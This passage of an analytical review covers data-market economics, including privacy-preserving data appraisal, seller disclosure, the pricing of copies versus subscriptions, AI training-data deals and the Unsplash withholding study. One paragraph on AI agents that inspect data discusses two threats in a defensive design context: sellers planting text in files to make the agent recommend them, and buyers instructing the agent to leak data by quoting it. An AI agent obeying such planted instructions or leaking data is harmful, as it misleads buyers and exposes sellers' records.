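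In these experiments, the noise meters access to the reviews but does little to protect their privacy. It is based on *differential privacy*, a standard that limits how much a release can reveal about one record. The limit is set by a number, ε. Changing the record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is 1, that factor is 2.7, which is meaningful protection. The main text of the paper gives ε as 1 for each query of a review, but the appendix gives 1 for each of the 1,024 numbers, or 1,024 in total. An ε that high gives no practical protection, and each further query weakens the guarantee.

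Mesana and colleagues fixed the noise and simulated buyers, without working out what the union should choose in response. The experiments therefore roughly estimate how many queries it takes to find good data, but they don't show how much noise a union should add or whether it would earn more by selling clean copies.

### Scoring data under encryption

The encrypted training test by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, is a form of secure multiparty computation. In a simpler one, Xu, van der Maaten and Hannun (2020), in *Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing*, avoided training altogether:

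1. The buyer trains a model on its own data and works out, without encryption, which small changes to the model would reduce its errors on the buyer's test set.
2. The buyer and the seller encrypt what they have.
3. Their computers calculate, under encryption, which way the seller's records would push the model, and how far that push agrees with the changes the buyer wants.
4. The two sides decrypt only the final score.

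Only the third step is slow, and it takes about as long as a single pass of training. In a test with ten sets of handwritten digits containing different amounts of mislabelling, the scores ranked the sets almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Encrypted training did slightly better at its best settings and much worse at others, and a buyer who can't watch the training has no easy way to choose the settings. On records of breast-cancer biopsies, the scores had a correlation of 0.88, and 0.81 when a third of the measurements were missing.

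The method can also fail. One buyer had ten times as many pictures of planes as of cars and wanted to recognise both equally well. The scores ranked sets with too few cars well (a correlation of 0.91), but among sets made up mostly of cars the correlation was only 0.25. The experiments used simple classifiers, and the mathematics behind the method doesn't cover the large neural networks that AI laboratories train.

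Xu and colleagues assume that both sides follow the rules while trying to learn what they can, but a seller has good reason to cheat. *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* describes two easy ways to do so. The seller can enter a better dataset than the one it means to deliver, or it can tamper with the calculation. For example, suppose the true score is 3, and the two computers hold it as the pieces 10 and −7. If the seller changes its 10 to 12, the result becomes 5 and the buyer can't tell.

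Stronger protocols catch tampering by attaching a secret check value to every piece. The seller publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its dataset in advance, and the protocol checks that the data under test match it, so the seller can't swap in different data. Wang and colleagues measured the earlier protocol's full-strength check at 119 seconds for 32 megabytes, with about a 1% chance of missing a false dataset. Theirs takes about two thousandths of a second, with a negligible chance of error. Such a check can't show that the records are genuine or that the seller had the right to sell them.

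Scoring is still the slow part. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the computers took 8,572 seconds and exchanged 6,674 gigabytes to process the single batch mentioned earlier. The standard batch in their experiments is 32 images. Wang and colleagues refer to a large model in their abstract, but they ran the benchmark on ViT-Tiny, a small image classifier, and calculated changes only to its last attention layer.

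The researchers simulated a connection of ten gigabits per second. At a tenth of that speed, just sending the data would take about 15 hours. If the total time grew in proportion to the number of batches, a dataset of 5,000 images would take about two weeks even at ten gigabits per second. The test ran on a single processor thread, so graphics processors and parallel machines should shorten the time considerably.

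The scores look accurate so far. When computed without encryption, they correlated at 0.83 to 0.97 with a reference measure of usefulness, while several rival methods sometimes ranked datasets in nearly reverse order. But each correlation covers only five or six datasets, and the reference measured how well one task transfers to another, not the improvement a buyer would see after full training.

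### Paying for the data that were tested

A trustworthy score leaves open who goes first. A buyer who pays first may receive poor data, and a seller who delivers first may never be paid. Tian and colleagues combine the test, the delivery and the payment:

1. Each seller gives the buyer a small free sample, and the buyer trains the prediction program described earlier.
2. Each seller enters its whole dataset and a secret key into an encrypted calculation. The buyer enters the program.
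3. The calculation gives the buyer an estimated Shapley value for each dataset, a locked copy of the data, and a fingerprint of the key that opens it.
4. A buyer who wants the data places the payment on a blockchain, on terms that release it only to someone who publishes the matching key.
5. The seller publishes the key to collect the money, and the buyer uses it to open the copy it already has.

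One calculation produces both the score and the locked copy, so a seller can't score well with good records and then deliver bad ones. The total work doesn't grow quickly with the number of sellers, because each seller does most of it with the buyer alone and all of them join only for a short last stage.

The buyer still keeps the free samples and learns what every dataset is worth to it, even if it buys none. The price depends on a prediction, not on a trained model, so a seller might try to influence the program through its sample. The researchers mention samples designed to lower rivals' scores, but leave that attack to future work. Their guarantees also assume that the buyer and the sellers don't cheat at the same time.

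### What the score gives away

Encryption hides the data while the computers work, but at least one side sees the result. Xu and colleagues point out that someone who collects enough scores could, in theory, reconstruct the seller's data or the buyer's model. They suggest that the buyer set a threshold in advance and learn only whether the dataset passes. A buyer who returns with a slightly different test each time still accumulates information, so a seller who allows testing should limit the number of tests.

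In *Should We Combine Our Data?*, Haghifam, Patel and colleagues (2026) study what two parties can learn when every message between them must satisfy differential privacy. They prove theorems and run no experiments. The theorems address the narrower question of whether any single classifier can fit both datasets. There may not be one if the parties label things differently, for example if one company counts unwanted advertising as spam and another counts only fraud.

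The researchers measure the conflict by the number of mistakes that the best available classifier makes on the combined data. A trusted outsider who saw everything could add a little noise to this number and still detect a conflict of roughly 1/ε mistakes. Without an outsider, the smallest detectable conflict is larger. If the classifier is a single cut-off on one measurement, it grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of m, the number of possible values, so the extra cost is slight. If the classifier weighs d features, the smallest detectable conflict can be at least proportional to

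d × log(m/d) / ε

With 100 features and a million possible records, that is around a thousand times the outsider's limit, ignoring constant factors. More data doesn't reduce the number of mistakes that can go unnoticed, but a thousand conflicting labels matter much less among ten million records than among ten thousand.

These limits apply to parties who want privacy that no amount of computing power could break. Parties who trust cryptography can replace the outsider with an encrypted calculation and add the noise inside it, with overhead similar to what Wang and colleagues report.

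### Trusted hardware and agents that forget

Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that is designed to keep out even the machine's owner. The buyer and seller first agree on a test program. The processor certifies that it is running that exact program, and each side encrypts its files so that only the program can open them. The program trains and tests the model on unencrypted data inside the sealed area, then releases the score. The files disappear when the program shuts down.

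This is much faster than calculating under encryption, so the buyer can run real training instead of an approximation. But both sides have to trust the manufacturer, and Wang and colleagues object that the hardware is specialised and expensive. They also point to a growing number of attacks that extract secrets from physical signals or patterns of memory use. One they cite, from 2025, stole neural networks' input data that such hardware was supposed to protect. *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* raises the same concern about Intel's version, SGX. A seller with a unique archive has more to fear from such an attack than one whose data will be out of date next month.

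The forgetful AI agents described earlier can examine data more flexibly. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* tested them in a simulated marketplace, where they bought passages of text to answer questions. Agents that could inspect the passages before buying produced better answers. Training data is harder to judge, because a record can be accurate and well written and still teach a model nothing new.

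Having an agent read a large dataset is also expensive. If the budget doesn't cover a million records, the agent will read a thousand, and the buyer again has to ask who chose them.

If the buyer runs the agent on its own computers, the seller has only the buyer's promise that no copy of the data remains after deletion, so the agent needs a sealed environment or a neutral operator. An agent that may explain its decision at length can also leak the data by quoting it, and a dishonest buyer could instruct it to do so. Limiting the agent's report to a yes or no prevents most of this leakage. The seller can cheat too, by planting text in the files that tells the agent to recommend them. The agent would be harder to manipulate this way if it ran a training test inside the sealed environment and based its answer only on the score.

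## What sellers disclose in actual data markets

Most buyers on real data marketplaces get much less help in judging quality than the simulated buyers in the experiments did. Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris surveyed 75 online marketplaces for their 2020 study of testing before purchase. On almost all of them, buyers had to decide using only the seller's description, a price and sometimes an outdated sample. The summary of the survey doesn't include the number of sellers who posted samples or the size of those samples, so it gives only a general picture of disclosure.

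The descriptions typically covered where the data came from and how the seller collected it. Buyers often chose between offers by the number of records, which was a poor guide to usefulness in the Chicago taxi experiment. A few marketplaces (Otonomo, Advaneo, Caruso and Battlefin) also had sandboxes for testing data. Dawex, Airbloc, Wibson and Databroker let buyers propose a price, but a buyer who can't tell what a dataset is worth doesn't know what price to propose.

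Datarade, a marketplace based in Germany, had more than 4,000 data products from over 600 sellers in the summer of 2024. Liu, Ma and Veldkamp (2025), in *Data sales and data dilution*, analysed the 3,206 products with complete information, from 445 sellers. Each product page names the seller, describes the data and their possible uses, and lists the ways to pay, but few pages show a price. The researchers mention that sellers often convey quality through a free sample, but they did not record who offered one or how big it was.

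Neither study describes the terms of an evaluation licence, such as how long a buyer may keep a sample or whether the seller sees the test results. Those terms matter a great deal in the models. In the free-sample model of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, sellers with enough rivals show as much as they can, but only if buyers can't reuse what they see.

On the face of it, the 2020 survey contradicts that prediction, because marketplaces with many sellers had little disclosure. But most of them also had no sandbox, so a seller who posted current, usable records would have been giving them away. An outdated sample makes sense in that position, because it gives away little of use. (It may also just be a file that nobody got round to replacing.)

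The number of sellers on a marketplace also overstates how many compete for the same buyer. Datarade sorts its products into 670 categories. Business contact lists are among the largest, with 414 of the sampled products, while 183 products are labeled as machine-learning data. If competition drives disclosure, sellers of contact lists should offer more generous samples than sellers in a category with three products. This would be fairly easy to check from the product pages, but the result would be hard to interpret if many of the 414 lists came from the same sources, because a sample of one would then reveal the quality of the others.

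### Why a seller of copies competes with itself

A seller can lose pricing power even when it has no rivals and the buyer knows exactly how good the data are. Liu and colleagues study data, such as a list of potential customers, that are worth less to a firm when its competitors have them too. The seller they study can't credibly promise to stop selling copies.

Suppose 100 competing firms could use a dataset. Each year, a firm that has it gains $10 for every firm that doesn't. Everyone values next year's money at 90% of this year's. If the seller could promise to stop at 50 copies, each buyer would gain $500 a year, which is worth $5,000 today, and the seller would collect $250,000 in total.

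But once those 50 firms have paid, the seller can earn more by selling a 51st copy, and the loss falls on the firms that have already bought. Buyers see this coming and pay less from the start. The paper's formulas give this sequence:

| Year | New buyers | Price per copy | Total buyers so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | $2,403 | 24 |
| 2 | 18 | $1,825 | 42 |
| 3 | 14 | $1,387 | 56 |
| 4 | 11 | $1,054 | 67 |

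The first 24 buyers would each pay about $7,600 if they were sure nobody else would ever get the data, but they pay less than a third of that. The seller's income over all years is worth about $120,000 today, less than half of what a believable promise to sell to nobody else would have brought in.

Sellers' contracts routinely forbid buyers to resell data, but Liu and colleagues give two reasons why a seller's own promise not to sell the data again is harder to enforce. The seller can alter the dataset slightly, as a dishonest reseller might, and claim that it is a different product. And if the seller breaks the promise, each buyer would rather let another pay for the lawsuit.

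A subscription works better because buyers pay for one year at a time and can see how many others have subscribed. A seller that signs up too many firms has to accept lower fees that same year, so it bears the loss itself. In the example, it stops at 50 subscribers and earns $25,000 a year, again worth $250,000 today, minus the cost of running the service. A subscription seller also has more reason to invest in good data. In the model, with these numbers, it raises quality about twice as far above the minimum as a seller of permanent copies does. For this reason, Liu and colleagues think some monopoly power over data can be good for consumers.

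Subscriptions pay off later than outright sales and cost something to set up. The model therefore predicts outright sales by sellers that need cash quickly, and for data that date fast or interest few competing buyers. Datarade's listings fit these predictions:

- Sellers offered licences by the month or year for 81% of products and one-off purchases for 64%. About half of the products came with both options.
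- A seller with two rounds of venture funding was 6.5 percentage points less likely to offer one-off purchases than a seller with one round.
- Products whose data date fastest were 17 points more likely to be available for one-off purchase. This comparison left out data with daily updates, because buyers of those need continuing access anyway.
- Products of interest to many competing firms were about 10 points more likely to come with a licence than products of interest to few.

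These are correlations, as Liu and colleagues say. Older, better-funded companies may prefer subscriptions for many reasons, including that investors like steady income. The researchers also found that data sellers' value grew less than half as much between funding rounds as that of the average startup in their sample, which is what we would expect if each new customer makes the product worse for the others. They did not check whether data sellers fail at a different rate from other startups, and such a difference could distort the comparison.

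Subscriptions probably protect sellers of AI training data less than the theoretical model implies. In that model, buyers lose the benefit of the data when they stop paying. A developer that has trained an AI model on an archive keeps what the AI model learned, so it has little reason to renew unless the seller has new material or the licence also covers models already trained. Subscriptions therefore protect sellers of a continuing feed better than sellers of a finished archive. A feed is also safer to sample, because last year's records can show its quality without replacing this year's.

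### What is public about AI data deals

AI developers buy most of their data outside these marketplaces. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas compiled 24 reported deals from 2020 to 2025 out of public announcements, company filings and the press. These six show the range:

| Seller and buyer | Reported price | Other published terms |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp to OpenAI, 2024 | Over $250 million for five years | Exclusive; part of the payment is credit for OpenAI's services |
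| Reddit to Google, 2024 | About $60 million a year | Not exclusive; continuing access to users' posts |
| Wiley to Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Perplexity, 2024 | $23 million | Limited term; use in a controlled environment |
| HarperCollins to Microsoft, 2024 | $5,000 per book | Half goes to the author; limits on reproducing text word for word |
| Freepik to AI firms, 2024 | About $6 million | Some 200 million images at 2 to 4 cents each |
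| Video creators to AI laboratories, 2025 | $1 to $4 per minute | Footage the creators had not published |

Several of the other entries are not dataset sales, including a legal settlement, two corporate investments, a satellite company's entire annual revenue and a collection of free web data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call the list incomplete but representative. It is hard to judge whether it is representative, because most deals are private and the public ones tend to involve well-known publishers and companies that have to report to shareholders. Wiley's price, for example, comes from a filing.

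Typically, the names, the type of data and a rough price may become public, but not what the buyer saw before signing. The list has no column for samples, trials or acceptance tests. One entry describes a pilot between large record companies and AI music startups, but the companies are testing a way of licensing music and have not disclosed the terms.

The list also provides little evidence about how exclusivity affects price. The News Corp deal is the only content licence in it labelled exclusive, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas cite it as evidence that exclusivity commands a premium. The model of a seller competing with itself gives a good reason to expect a premium. But News Corp also owns some of the world's best-known newspapers, which could also explain a high price, and a single deal isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

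Most of the published prices are fixed fees or flat rates. HarperCollins's $5,000 is the same for every book, however much a model learns from it. Arrow expected this kind of average pricing from buyers who can't judge individual items.

Fixed fees give sellers of good data a reason to prove its quality before a sale, but sellers of published work may not need to. Anyone can read Reddit, so a developer can judge the posts before negotiating. The developer is buying permission to use them and a convenient supply of new ones. This arrangement is close to Arrow's exception for sellers who hold rights over the *use* of their information.

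The extent of those rights is still in dispute. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle a case over its unauthorised use of books. That is less per book than HarperCollins's price for a licence, though the settlement also required Anthropic to delete data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that inspecting a dataset can't establish whether the seller has the right to license it. A sample therefore doesn't reduce this risk, which is one of the buyer's larger ones.

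Samples should matter more for unpublished and made-to-order data, but the evidence here is mostly anecdotal, like the earlier accounts of hospital extracts and of reviewers who check the same records twice. Cai reports that developers spread orders over many vendors, which suggests another way to judge quality. A developer can place a small order with each vendor, as a paid sample, and give more work to the ones that deliver good data.

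None of these accounts gives the size of a first order, the pass mark it has to meet or what happens to rejected records. Those details determine who pays for proving the data's quality. If the developer can reject the batch and keep the records, the seller has unintentionally provided a free sample.

Secrecy about prices and test results also helps developers keep the advantage that testing gives them in the model by He and colleagues. An archive owner who doesn't know what similar archives sold for, or how much they improved an AI model, has little evidence of their own archive's value besides the developer's offer.

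### Contributors who withhold future work

The best field evidence on withholding, though not about samples, comes from Unsplash, a website where photographers share about 6 million pictures for free. In the summer of 2020, Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 of them for training AI, including for commercial use. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024), by five researchers from the University of Lausanne and the business school Esade, compares what photographers with and without pictures in the dataset did after the release. The two groups had behaved similarly before it.

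Photographers whose work was in the dataset uploaded about 37% fewer new pictures than the others, according to the study's May 2025 version. The response varied with how much of their work was involved and with how widely people knew about image generators:

| Group or period | Fall in uploads |
|---|---|
| One picture in the dataset | 22% |
| Several pictures in the dataset | 45% |
| Before August 2022, when Stable Diffusion made image generation widely available | 34% |
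| After August 2022 | 49% |

Photographers in the dataset were only 0.75 to 0.84 percentage points less likely to keep their accounts, so nearly all of the decline in uploads came from people who stayed.

Esade's 2026 summary, *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, adds that over three years the release reduced the variety of new images on the site by about 4% and increased repetition by 2.5%. It also reports that the photographers did not post more on Instagram, so they had not moved their work there. They were three times as likely as the others to join Unsplash+, a paid service that bars the use of its images for AI training.

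Nobody asked the photographers why they uploaded less. AI training is a plausible reason because the response was stronger among professionals and people with more pictures in the dataset, and it grew after image generators became an obvious threat to their income. The estimate assumes that the two groups would have kept behaving alike without the release.

These photographers differ from sellers who withhold samples. Such a seller already has the data and hopes to get a better price for it, while a photographer who stops uploading reduces the amount of data that anyone will be able to buy later. A sandbox or a trusted test might persuade the seller to show more, but it would not satisfy a photographer who objects to unpaid training. Payment or a way to opt out might, as the move to Unsplash+ suggests.

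A model in which unpaid contributors gradually supply less would fit the Unsplash photographers better than one in which they leave, as sellers who get nothing always do in the Fairshare simulations. The photographers got nothing for the use of their work in training, and nearly all of them kept their accounts. The comparison is loose, because they had never expected to be paid for uploads.

The release also suggests that giving away samples can discourage contributors, an effect the economic models leave out. The 25,000 pictures were about 0.4% of the 6 million, yet the photographers who had taken them sharply reduced their contributions. Many sellers of training data are intermediaries like Unsplash that depend on people who don't share in the proceeds. If such a seller gives away a sample that developers may train on, it risks losing future supply from the people whose work is in it. Evaluation-only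 access would presumably upset these contributors less.

### How much publishers give away

None of these studies of data markets links the size of a sample to the price or sales of a dataset, so none directly tests the models' predictions about how much to show. The closest evidence comes from digital news, which is also easy to copy and hard to judge before buying. *Sampling Information Goods* (Stahl, Halbheer and colleagues, 2010) combines a model of free samples with data from German news websites and a survey of managers.

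Their model shows how a sample can both lose and win a sale. Suppose a reader expects a collection of articles to be worth 7 to her, and the price is 6. Without a sample, she buys it and gains 1. If the publisher gives away 20% of the articles, she can read those for free and gain 1.4, so she takes the sample instead. She then updates her opinion, giving the sample a weight equal to its share of the whole:

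new value = 0.2 × quality experienced + 0.8 × value expected

After that, she buys only if the new value is above 7.5, because the other 80% must be worth more than the price of 6. If the articles are as good as she expected, the new value is still 7 and the publisher has lost a sale. If their quality is 15, the new value is 8.6 and she buys. A reader who expected only 6 would not have bought without a sample, but the same experience raises her value to 7.8, so she buys too.

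Stahl and colleagues conclude that a firm should never offer a sample when readers expect more than they will find, but in their analysis readers draw no conclusion from a missing sample. In the unravelling argument described earlier, buyers would take a missing sample as a bad sign, so a firm with a disappointing product would lose customers whether or not it offered one.

The field data cover 45 national news websites in 2004 and 2005. The researchers obtained records of 1.1 million purchases from a payment company and used search software to count free and paid articles. Websites that gave away a larger share of their articles had more demand for their free content and slightly less for their paid content, but the difference in paid demand was too small to distinguish from chance. With 45 websites, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction, because only a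 correlation of about 0.3 or stronger would have been detectable.

A second analysis followed the websites over time. A 1% increase in free pages viewed per visit went along with an increase of about 1.2% in purchases per visit. Stahl and colleagues take this as support for giving more away. But page views measure how much people read, which depends on much more than how much the publisher offers. An election, for example, could raise both figures without any change in the share of content that was free.

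Stahl and colleagues surveyed 44 managers on how much of a film or book they would give away as a sample in nine hypothetical situations. On average the managers chose 23%, while the model recommended 37%. The gap was widest when customers relied heavily on their experience of the sample. The researchers conclude that managers use samples too little where samples work best.

That last conclusion looks doubtful, because the paper seems to contradict itself. In the version of the model behind the survey, the weight customers give to their experience is α^b, where α is the share given away. Since α is less than 1, a *smaller* b means more weight. The paper says that more weight calls for a smaller sample when the firm hopes to persuade every customer, which was the managers' task. This makes sense, since a few pages are enough to convince people who trust what they have read. For a product that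 is much better than people expect and earns no advertising income, the best sample under the formula is about 3% if b is 0.1 and 26% if b is 0.9.

Yet the samples recommended in the survey are largest where experience counts most. The analysis uses 0.1 for little weight and 0.9 for high weight, so the researchers may have reversed the scale. If they did, the managers' caution would have been closest to correct in the situations where the paper criticizes it most. The average gap might remain after a correction, but it would need to be recalculated.

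Even if the figure for news were sound, it would be a poor guide for sellers of training data, for two reasons. First, a news website earns advertising money from readers who never buy anything, which is partly why the model's recommended samples are so large. A data seller usually earns nothing from a buyer who only looks. Second, 23% of the articles in the news model provide only 23% of the value, whereas the buyer in the earlier example, who had 10 records of its own, would get about 77% of the value of a 100-record dataset from the first 23 records.
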